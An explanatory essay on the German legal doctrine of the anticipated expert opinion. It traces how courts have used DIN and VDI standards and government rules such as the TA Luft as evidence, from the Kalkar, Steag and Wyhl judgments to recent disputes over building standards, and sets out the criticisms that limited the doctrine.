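# Antizipiertes Sachverständigengutachten: the weight of technical standards in German courts and its bearing on AI standards

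## What is an anticipated expert opinion, and why did German law need one?

An anticipated expert opinion (antizipiertes Sachverständigengutachten) is a technical rule that a court treats as if experts had answered a recurring factual question before the dispute arose. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a workshop is too loud for the houses next door. The judge could appoint an acoustics expert, but a committee of engineers may already have published noise values for workshops near houses in general. The doctrine lets the judge use those values as evidence, much like a report the court had ordered. German lawyers developed the idea in the 1970s, in disputes over power stations and other large plants. It extends to government regulations and to the publications of private associations, above all DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and VDI, the Association of German Engineers.

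### Statutes without figures

German statutes on technical safety seldom contain figures. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which governs air pollution and noise from industrial plants, relies on the term "harmful environmental effects". Section 3 defines these as effects that can cause danger, considerable disadvantage or considerable nuisance to the public or to neighbours. This definition does not specify how much sulphur dioxide a power station may emit. Lawyers call such a term an indeterminate legal concept (unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff), because authorities and courts have to decide what it means case by case. Hans-Jürgen Papier explained in his 1981 lecture *Rechtskontrolle technischer Großprojekte* that the prevailing German doctrine had always required courts to review in full how an authority interprets and applies such a term, so a judge could not simply defer to the licensing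 authority.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) is the leading decision on this way of legislating. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of it sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for fast breeders, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

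On 8 August 1978 the Court held that the provision was precise enough. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of fundamental rights, whereas a formula open to new knowledge allows protection to keep pace. The Court acknowledged that when the legislature uses indeterminate terms, the authorities and, once there is litigation, the courts have to give those terms binding content and keep them up to date, making up what it called the "regulatory deficit".

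The Court also distinguished three benchmarks that a statute can set, which differ in how much a judge has to find out. The lowest is the accepted rules of technology (anerkannte Regeln der Technik), which are solutions tried and proven in practice. A court applying this benchmark only has to establish the majority opinion among practitioners, although that opinion lags behind technical development. The middle benchmark is the state of the art (Stand der Technik), the level reached by advanced methods whose practical suitability appears assured, whether or not most firms use them yet. Because general recognition no longer counts, judges and officials have to engage with engineers' disputes to establish what is necessary, suitable and avoidable. The highest benchmark is the state of science and technology (Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik), which follows the newest scientific knowledge.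 Brüggemeier, Falke and Joerges (1991) explain in *Product Safety Legislation in the Federal Republic of Germany* that under this benchmark the authority may not issue a permit if the latest findings call for a precaution that engineers cannot yet build.

Written standards help less as the legal benchmark becomes stricter. Practitioners write DIN standards, so a standard can come close to the majority opinion among practitioners. But it may not match the strictest benchmark, the state of science and technology. In *Rechtsprechung zu technischen Normen und normenähnlichen Dokumenten* (2016), a survey of 69 judgments, the lawyer Thomas Wilrich points out that DIN's own rules require its committees to take the state of science and technology into account, along with economic conditions, but not necessarily to adopt it.

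### The judge and the expert

A judge who lacks technical knowledge usually relies on a court-appointed expert. German courts generally have neither in-house experts nor expert judges, according to EUFJE's *Questionnaire 2019 Germany* (2019), the German reply to a survey by a European forum of environmental judges. The court sets the questions in an order for evidence and appoints a neutral expert, who delivers a written report and may have to explain it at the hearing. Hegele (1993), in *Die Bedeutung von Sachverständigengutachten für die richterliche Rechtskonkretisierung im Umweltschutz*, classes the expert as a means of evidence and as the judge's aide in finding the facts, with no authority to take part in finding the law. The judge evaluates the opinion freely, which means he or she must be able to follow the reasoning, may find it unconvincing, and can order a second opinion.

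German administrative courts rarely appoint experts, according to the German report for a 2026 seminar of ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts. Judges do so only when one party has submitted expertise, another party has substantially questioned it, and the court cannot resolve the matter with its own knowledge.

In the nuclear cases of the 1970s, courts that decided technical questions themselves reached contradictory answers. Papier recalled that the Administrative Court of Freiburg rejected the licensing authority's expert assessment and held that the reactor planned at Wyhl needed an additional mechanical shield in case its pressure vessel burst. The Administrative Court of Würzburg decided the same question the other way for the reactor at Grafenrheinfeld. Papier saw a danger that judges trying to establish the facts completely would misread them through amateur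 reasoning.

To solve this problem, Fritz Werner, a former president of the Federal Administrative Court, had proposed that judges treat the authority's decision on a technical term as they would an expert's, and depart from it only if the authority had started from the wrong facts, acted arbitrarily or followed the wrong procedure. In Papier's view, existing law did not allow such a general limit on review, because the Code of Administrative Court Procedure requires courts to decide whether a permit is lawful, not whether it is plausible. The anticipated expert opinion avoids this difficulty, at least in theory, because a court that takes a technical rule as evidence still reviews the permit in full but does not have to re-examine the science in every case.

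Plenty of written technical knowledge was available for the purpose. Lukes (1981) observed that in many fields one person could no longer supply the expertise that legal decisions require, and that many people had to work together to provide it. Standards committees are one form of this cooperation. In December 1966 the Common Committee for Technology had asked the state to set only general requirements and leave the precise means to technical and scientific bodies, in a resolution that Brüggemeier and colleagues quote.

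DIN is a private registered association, and the Federal Administrative Court stated in 1996, in a decision that Wilrich reproduces, that DIN has no power to make law. The Higher Administrative Court in Munich added in 2014 that DIN standards cannot claim to be binding because they lack democratic legitimation and the public generally has no free access to them. A judge therefore could not apply a DIN standard as a legal rule and needed some other ground for relying on it.

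### How a standard enters a case

A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Even a voluntary standard can affect a judgment in three ways.

A statute or ordinance can refer expressly to a technical standard. If it refers to one particular edition, the content of that edition binds both citizens and authorities. Brüggemeier and colleagues regard this as merely a way to shorten the law's text, because the legislature can check the standard before adopting it. A directly binding reference to whatever edition is current is far more doubtful, because a private committee could then change the law by revising the standard. German scholars objected that this amounted to a disguised transfer of law-making power.

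Alternatively, the statute may contain a general clause that refers to technical practice, such as a duty to observe the accepted rules of technology. Only the clause is binding, and the standard shows what compliance looks like. The Appliances Safety Act, the German law on the safety of technical products, worked this way. The Federal Labour Ministry checked and listed DIN standards, and authorities were to accept appliances that met a listed standard. Manufacturers could choose another solution if it was at least as safe, and the authorities could still intervene against a concrete risk.

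Finally, a court can use a standard as evidence. Many statutes mention neither standards nor technical practice, and the court must decide only whether, for example, fumes are harmful or someone took the care that the situation required. In 2015, the Local Court of Meschede had to decide what protection from loud music the organiser of a carnival event in a marksmen's hall owed the guests. Wilrich reports that the court took part 5 of DIN 15905, a standard on sound exposure from loudspeaker systems, as its measure. The anticipated expert opinion is a theory about this use of standards as evidence. The use overlaps with the application of general clauses, since a court may also consult a standard as evidence of what the accepted rules of technology are.

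### From Breuer's articles to the Steag judgment

Courts consulted private guidelines before there was a theory to justify it. In 1966 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, allowed trial judges to use the scheme in VDI guideline 2058 on noise only as a general indication. Judges had to keep in mind the limits of noise measurement and rely in the end on their own perception, with an expert's help if necessary.

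For the concept of the anticipated expert opinion, Papier referred mainly to two articles by the legal scholar Rüdiger Breuer. The first, whose title translates as "Direct and indirect reception of technical rules by the legal order", appeared in the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts* in 1976 (vol. 101, p. 46; Papier cites the discussion beginning at p. 79). The second, published in the *Deutsches Verwaltungsblatt* in 1978, dealt with the legal significance in licensing procedures of administrative regulations under section 48 of the Immission Control Act. The Federal Administrative Court considered a regulation of this type that same year, and the journal printed the judgment with a note by Breuer.

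The court delivered that judgment on 17 February 1978 (case 1 C 102/76, volume 55 of its official reports, page 250). Lawyers call it the Steag or Voerde judgment, after the energy company and its power station site at Voerde on the Lower Rhine. Iqony's *End comes after 47 years* describes the site as one of the largest hard-coal sites in Germany. The Higher Administrative Court in Münster had already ruled on Voerde. Von Holleben's commentary on that ruling, *Der Standort industrieller Anlagen* (1977), treated it as a matter of where industrial plants may stand under section 5 of the Act, which obliges operators to prevent harmful environmental effects.

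To apply such a duty, a court has to know at what concentration air pollution becomes harmful. The TA Luft, the German government's technical instructions on air quality, contained immission values for this purpose. These concern the pollution that arrives where people live and crops grow, as distinct from the emissions that leave a chimney.

The TA Luft then in force, of 28 August 1974, was a general administrative regulation. Such regulations instruct the authorities but, on the traditional view, do not bind the courts. According to Papier, the Federal Administrative Court nevertheless bound authorities and, above all, judges fairly strictly to the TA Luft's values. The judgment, as he quotes it, described these values as established scientific findings, centrally determined and made available. On this reading, the specialists behind the TA Luft had already determined, for all licensing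 cases, whether a given level of pollution can cause harmful environmental effects, a question that a court would otherwise put to its own expert.

The court relied on values from 1974, but their scientific basis was under discussion again within days. On 20 February 1978, three days after the judgment, a five-day expert hearing opened on the medical, biological and ecological basis for defining harmful air pollution. A report on pollution control in the Bundestag's papers refers readers to the transcript of that hearing for the current state of knowledge about the effects of pollutants.

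The Steag case concerned a government regulation, the TA Luft, and not a private standard. The regulation has a basis in statute, and the executive answers for it. The preamble of a later version, the Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und Reaktorsicherheit's *Erste Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zum Bundes–Immissionsschutzgesetz* (2002), cites section 48 of the Act and records a prior hearing of the interested circles. Courts later explained the TA Luft's force differently, on the basis of this governmental origin, and that explanation does not apply to DIN or VDI standards.

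In the years after the judgment, however, lawyers used the construction for both kinds of document. Papier's 1981 list included the TA Luft, its counterpart for noise (the TA Lärm), DIN standards and VDI guidelines. The noise rules show how easily lawyers could extend the construction from public to private documents. The TA Lärm and VDI guideline 2058 both gave values of 50 decibels by day and 35 by night for purely residential areas, and 55 and 40 for general residential areas. A judge who follows the TA Lärm because of the expertise behind its figures has little reason to reject the same figures in a guideline written by engineers. The Federal Social Court also applied the construction to the medical guidelines that doctors used to assess degrees of disability.

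Papier was uneasy about the extension. He argued that the German system of legal sources could certainly not justify adhering so strictly to these texts, so the justification depended entirely on the assumption that they really were expert opinions.

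## What does a standard prove in court, and how can it be rebutted?

If a court treats a technical standard as an expert opinion, the parties must be able to challenge it as they would any other expert opinion. The court therefore identifies the statutory term, checks whether the standard addresses the same technical question, infers from the standard what the term requires, and then hears evidence against that inference.

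A judgment of the Higher Regional Court in Hamm of 21 December 2010, which Wilrich quotes, follows this pattern. The court had to decide how safe a bottle of barbecue fuel gel must be. DIN 66358 required a dosing valve fixed firmly to the bottle. TÜV, a testing organisation, had tested the joint in the way the standard prescribed, which suggested that the bottle was safe enough. An expert then explained that the test applied only pulling forces, although users also lever the cap, for example when it has stuck. The expert demonstrated at a hearing that the valve came loose if someone pulled the cap off at a slight angle. The court was convinced and considered the prescribed test inadequate.

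How much a standard can prove depends on what the law or contract requires. Under section 633 of the Civil Code, building work is free of defects if it has the agreed quality or, if none was agreed, suits its intended use. The VOB/B, a set of contract terms for construction, also requires compliance with the accepted rules of technology. A DIN standard can be direct evidence of those rules, but is weaker evidence that the work suits its intended use. The construction lawyer Holdschik (2025), in *Müssen Sanierungen tatsächlich den a.a.R.d.T. genügen, um ordnungsgemäß zu sein?*, points out that work can be defective even if the builder followed every accepted rule.

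Whether the standard addresses the right question can decide a case by itself. Bergmann-Streyl's *Inhalt und Bedeutung der allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik aus baurechtlicher Sicht* summarises two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice on sound insulation. In 2007 the court held that the 1989 edition of DIN 4109 contained only minimum requirements to prevent unreasonable disturbance, so its values were unsuitable from the outset as accepted rules of technology where buyers could expect normal comfort. In 2009 it held that the buyer of a new flat was not limited to those minimum values even where the contract expressly mentioned DIN 4109. A builder who wants to deliver less than the usual comfort must say so clearly and explain the consequences.

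If no standard fits a case exactly, a court may apply a similar one by analogy. In 1992 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt had to decide how hot the casing of a sunbed may become. No standard set a limit for sunbeds, so the court applied VDE 0700, which covered comparable surfaces on household appliances. Such an analogy is easier to challenge than a standard that covers the product directly, because the opponent can argue that people use the two products differently.

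### Three effects that are easy to confuse

In the strict sense, an anticipated expert opinion answers a question of technical fact, such as how strongly vibration affects a building. The Administrative Court in Arnsberg used DIN 4150 part 3, a standard on vibration, in this way in 2005. It held that the standard rests on constantly updated scientific findings and that, although it is not binding, a court can use it as evidence. Anyone who disputes such evidence has to challenge the science or the measurements, as they would with a report from a court-appointed expert.

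The factual presumption that a DIN standard states the accepted rules of technology is about what engineers think. It matters only where a statute, a contract or a duty of care refers to what practitioners accept. In 1991 the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg based the presumption on how DIN standards are developed and on the professional authority of the people and bodies involved. To rebut it, a party has to show that most practitioners think or work differently. Criticizing the standard on technical grounds is not enough, because a sound new method may not yet have gained acceptance.

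Prima facie evidence (Beweis des ersten Anscheins) lets a court infer from a typical course of events that, in the individual case, someone breached a duty or a breach caused the damage. In 2001 the Higher Regional Court in Celle applied this to DIN standards that protect people from injury. The court reasoned that such standards record experience of typical dangers, so violating one suggests that the violation caused the accident. The person responsible then has to cast doubt on that inference, and might do so with facts that make another cause a serious possibility.

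Prima facie evidence can also help the person who followed the standard. *DIN-Normen und Rechtssetzung* (2019), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), says that such evidence will regularly suggest that someone who applied a DIN standard performed the contract and delivered a product without defects. DIN's *Standards and the law* likewise says that a judge can take a manufacturer's compliance as prima facie evidence of due diligence.

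Different evidence is needed to rebut each of these effects. Suppose a visitor falls from a staircase whose handrail is lower than a DIN standard recommends. The owner may accept that the standard states the accepted rules but argue that the visitor fainted, which would undermine only the inference that the low handrail caused the fall. Evidence that most builders no longer follow the standard would weaken the presumption that it states the accepted rules, but would not settle whether the lower handrail was safe.

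### The presumption in the highest courts

On 10 March 1987 the Federal Court of Justice described DIN standards as recommendations for voluntary use. It said that users may examine them critically in light of the technology already achieved, particularly a newly introduced standard, which still had to prove itself as an accepted rule. The court also stressed the great importance of standards for quality and for the safety of mass-produced goods.

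A year later, on 1 March 1988, the court held that DIN standards reflect the accepted rules for the people concerned and are therefore "particularly suited" to determining what safety requires. The two rulings are compatible, since a court can treat a voluntary text as good evidence. The court combined them in a judgment of 13 March 2001, published by Haufe, a legal publisher, holding that standards generally do not set out everything a person must do to protect others, but that courts can regularly use them to establish the content and extent of a duty of care.

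The Federal Administrative Court held on 30 September 1996 (4 B 175/96) that a DIN standard does not become an accepted rule merely by existing. The standard expresses the majority opinion only if it matches the methods practitioners mainly use, which is often but not always the case. The court also noted that committee members bring their own interests, so standards are often compromises, a point it had made more sharply in 1987.

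The court nevertheless accepted a factual presumption that the safety provisions in DIN standards would withstand objective scrutiny, because committees adopt the standards under certain procedural safeguards. This presumption does not establish that most practitioners accept those provisions. Besides DIN standards, authorities may use as evidence technical knowledge that nobody has codified in the same way.

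The civil senates (panels) of the Federal Court of Justice disagree about whether DIN standards are presumed to state the accepted rules. On 14 May 1998 the VII Civil Senate, which hears construction cases, held that DIN standards can state the accepted rules or lag behind them (VII ZR 184/97). On 24 May 2013 the V Civil Senate, which deals with jointly owned apartment buildings, held that DIN standards are presumed to state the accepted rules (V ZR 182/12).

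In the 2013 case, as Holdschik describes it, an expert hired by one of the owners found dry rot and other wood-destroying fungi in the roof and ceilings and recommended extensive repairs under DIN 68800. The owners' association, whose own expert saw at most slight damage to the ceilings, rejected the repairs. The owner sued and won at every level of court. The V Civil Senate held that repairs of serious structural defects must in principle follow the DIN standard. It limited the presumption to the current edition and allowed the other side to rebut it. Whether the standard lagged behind the accepted rules was a matter for an expert.

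The senate confirmed this ruling on 23 May 2025 (V ZR 39/24), as Bergmann-Streyl notes. But Holdschik objects that in 2013 the senate supported the presumption only by citing legal literature. For the required standard of repair, it relied on a supposedly similar VII Civil Senate case about sound insulation in new flats.

In a 2024 comment on a draft law, quoted by Holdschik, the VII Civil Senate itself stated that no such presumption exists in its case law. *Stellungnahme zum Eckpunktepapier der Ministerien zum Gebäudetyp E*, by the construction-law association Baugerichtstag, reports that the senate's presiding judge has made the same objection. A claimant's position may therefore depend on whether the dispute concerns a building contract or the management of an apartment building.

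One compromise is to limit the presumption to safety. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf took this approach on 9 February 2023 in a dispute over DIN 18015-2, which recommends how many electrical connections a home should have. The court thought that safety provisions in DIN standards probably carry the presumption, but that it did not apply to the recommended number of connections, which went far beyond what safety required and described only a level of comfort. The court's wording closely follows DIN 820-1, the standard for DIN's own work, in which DIN asserts a presumption for safety provisions. DIN's assertion cannot create the presumption, because, as the court in Lüneburg put it in 1991, the validity that a DIN standard claims for itself does not matter.

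In June 2024 the Federal Ministry of Justice proposed amending the Civil Code to require courts to presume that building standards with safety provisions are accepted rules and that standards describing only fittings and comfort are not. The VII Civil Senate opposed the draft. In their agreement of April 2025, the coalition parties went further and promised that a departure from the accepted rules would no longer be a defect. According to the lawyer Halstenberg (2026), the ministries' subsequent policy paper attributes the problem to a widespread legal practice of presuming that technical standards are accepted rules. If parliament adopts the plan, the presumption will matter less in disputes over building defects, though it could still matter after an accident.

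### Four grounds for departing from a standard

In *Verbindlich oder unverbindlich?*, an article from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, Wilrich and Corrado Mattiuzzo write that courts should be cautious about relying on a standard when it does not fit the case or is wrong, incomplete or outdated.

A general standard may not fit a particular machine or building. In 2001 the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe assessed the feed area of a chopping machine. DIN 31001 contained general rules on safety distances, but the agricultural accident insurers had issued a leaflet on this type of machine. Relying on an expert, the court gave the leaflet precedence, and the machine complied with it. For buildings, Holdschik explains that committees write technical rules mainly for new construction, so owners of existing buildings may be able to follow a standard only approximately.

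A standard can also be technically incorrect or fail to match what practitioners accept. Evidence of this may come from the standards body itself. DIN 1986-30, a standard on drains, had set rigid inspection deadlines up to the end of 2015, but the standards body later withdrew them. For this reason, the Higher Administrative Court in Munich doubted in November 2014 whether the standard always expressed what experts accept. It left the question open because it saw good reasons to depart from the standard's assumptions in any case.

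The fuel-gel manufacturer could not rely on its successful test because the standard was incomplete. The bottle had withstood the forces that the standard covered, but not other foreseeable forces. Wilrich and Mattiuzzo emphasise that there is no presumption of completeness. In a 1983 case about spectator safety at a sports venue, the Federal Court of Justice held that standards do not always set the upper limit of what someone may have to do. Judges still have to assess for themselves how much protection the potential victims deserve.

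The leading case on outdated standards is the Federal Court of Justice's judgment of 27 September 1994. It concerned a breathing monitor whose electrode leads had plugs that could fit into a mains socket. The manufacturer knew of a fatal accident and knew that the same danger had materialised several times. A new DIN standard to prevent electrode leads from being connected to the mains was still being prepared. The court held that complying with DIN standards is not enough if technology has moved beyond them, or if use of a device has revealed dangers that the standards do not yet address. A manufacturer must correct a known defect even if its competitors have not yet done so.

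The manufacturer had particular reason to act before the new standard appeared, because one of its employees chaired the working group revising the old one. The manufacturer and the German standards commission for electrical engineering had sent out warnings, but these did not help the manufacturer's case, because laypeople also used the monitor and nobody could ensure that the warnings reached all of them.

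In many disputes, the hardest part is finding out what practitioners currently accept. Experts may report only how they would do the work themselves. On 22 November 2024, the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court ruled that a court may not rely on an expert's personal view of the accepted rules and must direct the expert to informative sources. Holdschik considers the presumption almost impossible to rebut in practice, partly because experts often do not know the legal criteria for an accepted rule.

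Evidence that engineers use a standard is ambiguous too. DIvB's *Werden Normen und technische Regeln von der Mehrheit von Fachleuten als allgemein ...* (2025) questions whether use alone can turn a standard into an accepted rule. Engineers may follow a standard they consider excessive because they fear liability, in which case the presumption helps produce the practice that later seems to confirm it.

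### Why compliance and breach are not mirror images

A standard describes one way of dealing with typical dangers. If a manufacturer complied with it, a court can infer that the product was safe against those dangers. Compliance is therefore strong evidence of care, but the injured person can still win by showing that the case involved a danger the standard did not cover, as with the levered cap or the electrode plug.

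DIN accepts that a product that departs from a standard is not necessarily defective, because the standard is voluntary and the manufacturer may have achieved the same safety by other means. The main practical effect of departing from it is that the manufacturer has more to prove. The manufacturer has to prove in some other way that the product meets the usual requirements. If an accident has happened, the inference from Celle may also apply, and the manufacturer then has to explain why the breach did not cause the accident.

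Some courts infer liability from a breach much more readily. In 2013 the Local Court in Ahaus convicted a managing director, a project manager and a carpenter of negligent homicide over a climbing frame. Under DIN EN 1176, as the court summarised it, the gap between the frame's parapet and the ceiling had to be either at most 8.9 centimetres or more than 23. Wilrich notes that the court gave no legal reasoning beyond the breach of the standard. Under the principles of the Federal Court of Justice, it should also have explained why due care required those measurements in this case.

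### A draft standard for scaffolding

The scaffolding case shows how one version of a standard can help to rebut another. The 1980 edition of DIN 4420 strictly required a calculation to prove that a scaffold was stable. A later draft allowed exceptions, but in November 1989 the Administrative Court in Braunschweig gave it no weight. On 6 September 1991 the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg decided that the draft stated the accepted rules of technology and that the stricter requirement no longer did.

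The court in Lüneburg gave particular weight to the makeup of the committee behind the draft. Eight members came from science and structural engineering, six represented manufacturers and users, and four came from building control, the trade inspectorate and the accident insurers. The court therefore regarded the draft as the work of a broad range of specialists, not just of the companies that build scaffolding.

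The court then noted that the disputed provision of the draft had entered the final standard unchanged on 1 December 1990. It concluded that the specialists invited to comment had raised no serious objection, and that most experts had accepted exceptions at least since the draft's publication. This rebutted the presumption in favour of the older rule. The conclusion is plausible, but it depended on hindsight, because the court in Braunschweig could not know in 1989 whether the provision would be included in the final standard.

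According to the judgment, companies' opposition to a standard, or even their failure to apply it, is not enough to rebut it, because companies often resist rules that burden them. General acceptance requires a majority of experts, not unanimity. The court therefore saw no need to hear representatives of the scaffolding trade for their views on the 1980 requirement.

Other courts have been more reluctant to use drafts. The Administrative Court in Aachen held in 1980 that a rule could not count as generally accepted before its authorised final version had appeared. In the chopping machine case, the court in Karlsruhe observed that a draft had merely opened the discussion about safety rules. A manufacturer could not be expected to treat it as the established level of safety when putting the machine on the market.

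### A draft guideline for cattle sheds

Two higher administrative courts disagreed about draft guideline VDI 3473 on emissions from cattle farming. Courts need such guidance to decide how far a cattle shed must be from houses to keep the smell tolerable. In March 1995 the court in Kassel relied on the draft. It noted that experts from science, business and administration had written the draft on their own responsibility, and it found their work plausible and easy to follow. The draft seemed to the court suitable for setting distances based on empirical evidence and the latest scientific knowledge.

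In April 2012 the court in Munich rejected both this draft and the draft of VDI 3474 on odours from livestock farming, because their history showed that they were controversial. One had met numerous objections and never left the draft stage, and work on the other had stopped. The court preferred two research reports from the *Gelbe Hefte* series, one from March 1994 on odour emissions from cattle sheds and one from June 1999 on inspections in which people traced the smell around such sheds. It considered their findings comprehensible and sufficiently supported by empirical evidence.

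The passage of time explains part of the disagreement. In 1995 the cattle-shed draft might still have become a final guideline, as the scaffolding draft had become a final standard, but by 2012 there was no longer any prospect of that. New research cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the first report preceded the Kassel judgment by a year. The courts also assessed reliability differently. Kassel emphasised the drafters' expertise, while Munich gave more weight to the draft's reception and to field measurements.

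## Why did critics and courts limit the doctrine?

From the early 1980s, critics disputed that a technical standard, even a current and complete one, can take the place of an expert. They objected to who writes standards, what committees decide in them, and how little a litigant can do to test the result. In 1987 the Federal Administrative Court made much of the same criticism.

### Experts who represent industries

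The court ruled on 22 May 1987 in a road noise dispute known as the Meersburg case. As Wilrich quotes the judgment, the court conceded that DIN composes its committees so that they have the expertise their task requires. But the members, it said, also include representatives of particular industries and companies, who argue for their own interests. In a dispute, therefore, a judge may not uncritically treat a committee's results as "congealed expertise" (geronnener Sachverstand) or as pure research findings.

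The court added that standards are also agreements between interested parties who want to influence the market, so they do not meet the requirements of neutrality and impartiality that apply to court experts. This seriously weakened the doctrine, which treats a standard like the report of such an expert.

The court acknowledged that standards make products uniform, comparable and interchangeable, and that they help authorities treat everyone alike when setting requirements for materials and buildings. A judge may still learn from a standard, but has to ask whose interests shaped it.

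Standards bodies reply that a mixture of interests is a safeguard. DVGW, the German association that writes technical rules for gas and water, accepts that standards which supplement or replace state regulation need democratic legitimation, and argues that broad participation by business, science, administration, politics and society is the best way to achieve it. DIN can also point to its 1975 contract with the federal government, under which it takes account of the public interest, and to the federal ministries' seats on its governing board.

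The reply is convincing where committee members have opposing interests. Accident insurers pay for injuries and manufacturers pay for stronger scaffolds, so each side has a reason to check the other's figures. The reply is weaker where the people who bear the consequences, such as the neighbours of a noisy plant, have no representative on the committee.

Some courts have paid little attention to the warning. In March 2014 the Regional Court in Göttingen held that VDI guideline 2700, on securing loads on vehicles, met the requirements of expertise, neutrality and independence because specialists from industry, road haulage, the accident insurers, TÜV and the vehicle manufacturers had written it together. The Federal Administrative Court, by contrast, had treated the presence of industry representatives as a reason for caution.

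### Figures that weigh one interest against another

In its 1987 judgment, the court called for special restraint where a standard goes beyond technical questions and weighs competing interests. It held that such decisions belong to democratically legitimated lawmaking.

With noise limits, for example, an engineer can measure how many decibels reach a bedroom and a doctor can estimate how many people will wake up, but neither can determine by measurement how much noise residents must accept so that a factory can run at night. That depends on how much the residents' sleep should count against the factory's production.

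On 18 December 1990, the court applied this distinction to DIN 18005, a standard on noise in town planning. No statute set limits for the noise that residents of housing areas must tolerate, but the court refused to use the standard as a binding limit. It reasoned that the standard weighed opposing interests rather than simply recording expert knowledge, and that only democratically legitimated lawmaking could set limits for each type of area.

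The court also relied on the standard's wording, which refers to orientation values rather than limits. These values appear in a supplement, DIN's *Schallschutz im Städtebau* (1987), which describes its content as information without additional standardised provisions.

Papier had used a similar distinction in 1981 to criticise the courts. In urgent proceedings over power stations, some judges had replaced the official forecasts of electricity demand with their own, often based on information from private research institutes. Papier objected that such forecasts contain political decisions about how much economic growth to aim for, and that these decisions belong to a government answerable to parliament. A private committee has no better claim than a judge to make them.

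The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because most safety standards contain some judgment about acceptable risk. A court that rejected every standard containing a value judgment would have few left to use. Papier described risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its extent, which is a scientific quantity, but regarded how much risk people must accept as a partly legal question.

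Wilrich found two decisions to the contrary. In February 1995 the Administrative Court in Berlin held that exceeding the noise values in VDI guideline 2058 justified the conclusion that the noise was unreasonable. The court also remarked that the issue involved society's evaluation of scientific findings, which is not in principle an expert's task. That remark undermines the analogy between guidelines and expert opinions, because if a guideline counts as an expert opinion, it should not be able to settle questions outside an expert's role.

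The other decision came from the Higher Regional Court in Cologne in January 2002. A painter had worked near live medium-voltage equipment, and the court derived a duty from DIN 57105 to have electrically qualified or trained people supervise him. Wilrich points out that a requirement about who must supervise whom is more a legal rule than a technical finding.

### A committee cannot take the stand

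The parties to a lawsuit can reject a court-appointed expert for bias on the same grounds as a judge, and they can question the expert at the hearing. Under section 839a of the Civil Code, in force since 2002, an expert who intentionally or through gross negligence gives an incorrect opinion is liable for any damage a party suffers from a judgment based on it.

None of these means works well against a standard. The committee did not write it for a particular case, and its members do not appear in court to explain why they chose one value over another. A party also has no procedure for rejecting a committee for bias. DIN describes a standard as a mere recommendation under section 675 of the Civil Code. That section exempts people who give recommendations from liability unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes them liable.

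The claimant in a Mannheim case attacked the standards body DVGW itself, alleging personal animosities between its leading figures. The dispute concerned the renovation of drinking-water pipes with an inner coating of epoxy resin, a method the claimant considered better than the accepted rules required. In October 2014 the Regional Court found the allegation unconvincing, noting that the Federal Environment Agency trusted DVGW to help establish the accepted rules. DVGW had withdrawn its worksheets on the coatings in 2011, after years of debate and for lack of data, and the court inferred that experts had not agreed on the risk. The court judged DVGW's reliability mainly by its reputation and publications, without the formal test that would apply to an individual expert.

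Defenders of the doctrine can answer that a committee working years before a dispute cannot favour a party it does not know. DIN also publishes drafts for comment, so specialists can object to them, which they could not do with an expert's report. Above all, a party can still ask the court to appoint an expert, as the fuel-gel case showed.

But this answer is incomplete, because a committee that does not know the parties may still know that injured users will be suing manufacturers. And the right to an expert helps only a party who can first give the court a reason to doubt the standard, which is difficult if the committee has not published its reasoning.

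### The objection to the name

Other critics thought the term "expert opinion" was wrong. Klaus Vieweg examined the function and legal significance of anticipated expert opinions in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a leading law journal, in 1982. A year later, Fritz Nicklisch and Andreas Rittstieg expressed doubts in the titles of separate articles in the same journal. Nicklisch asked whether technical rules were expert opinions in the legal sense, and Rittstieg asked whether the term was a *falsa demonstratio*, the legal term for a wrong description.

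Papier had already objected that only the label "anticipated expert opinion" supported the courts' strict adherence to technical standards. The label does not justify that strictness, because a judge must evaluate an expert opinion freely and may reject it. A standard that judges have to follow works as a legal rule and needs a basis in law.

One reply is that the name does little harm as long as courts allow rebuttal. Many courts now describe standards more modestly. In 2004 the Administrative Court in Munich called VDI guideline 3471, on pig farming, a generally indispensable aid to decisions but only a "rough guide" in the individual case. In 2013 the Administrative Court in Trier described technical standards as merely an aid to interpretation. These descriptions are closer to how standards are actually used, but they leave unclear how much evidence a litigant needs to outweigh one.

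### Wyhl gives government rules another basis

The Federal Administrative Court resolved the difficulty for government regulations by dropping the comparison with an expert. Lower courts had prepared the way. In March 1980, as Papier reports, the Administrative Court in Schleswig declined to replace the authorities' assessment of the risks of the Brokdorf nuclear power station with its own. It reasoned that a court reviews a licence and does not repeat the licensing procedure.

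The leading judgment, issued on 19 December 1985 (BVerwGE 72, 300), concerned the reactor at Wyhl. The court in Freiburg had demanded an additional shield for the reactor eight years earlier. The Federal Administrative Court held that the Atomic Energy Act makes the executive responsible for assessing risks and evaluating scientific disputes. Courts check whether the authority investigated sufficiently and did not act arbitrarily, but they do not replace its evaluation with their own.

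The case also involved a federal guideline for calculating how much radiation people receive from a plant's discharges. Ordinary administrative regulations bind only officials, but the court classified this guideline as a norm-concretising administrative regulation. Such a regulation specifies a standard of protection that the legislature deliberately left to the executive, and courts must respect it within the limits set by the statute.

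Courts later applied this reasoning to the TA Luft and, in a 2007 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court, to its counterpart for noise, the TA Lärm. The Immission Control Act authorises the federal government to issue both with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The values now bind courts mainly because a politically responsible body had authority to choose them, and less because of their scientific quality. This also answers the objection about value judgments, since the government may weigh health against industry.

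After this change, a litigant can no longer defeat a value in the TA Luft just by presenting a better expert. The litigant has to show that the regulation conflicts with higher law, that new scientific findings have made it outdated, or that the case is too unusual for the regulation to cover.

Wyhl did not strengthen the position of private standards, because no statute gives DIN or VDI the task of completing a law and no minister answers to parliament for their figures. A DIN standard therefore remained evidence, while the regulation at the centre of the Steag case moved into a different category.

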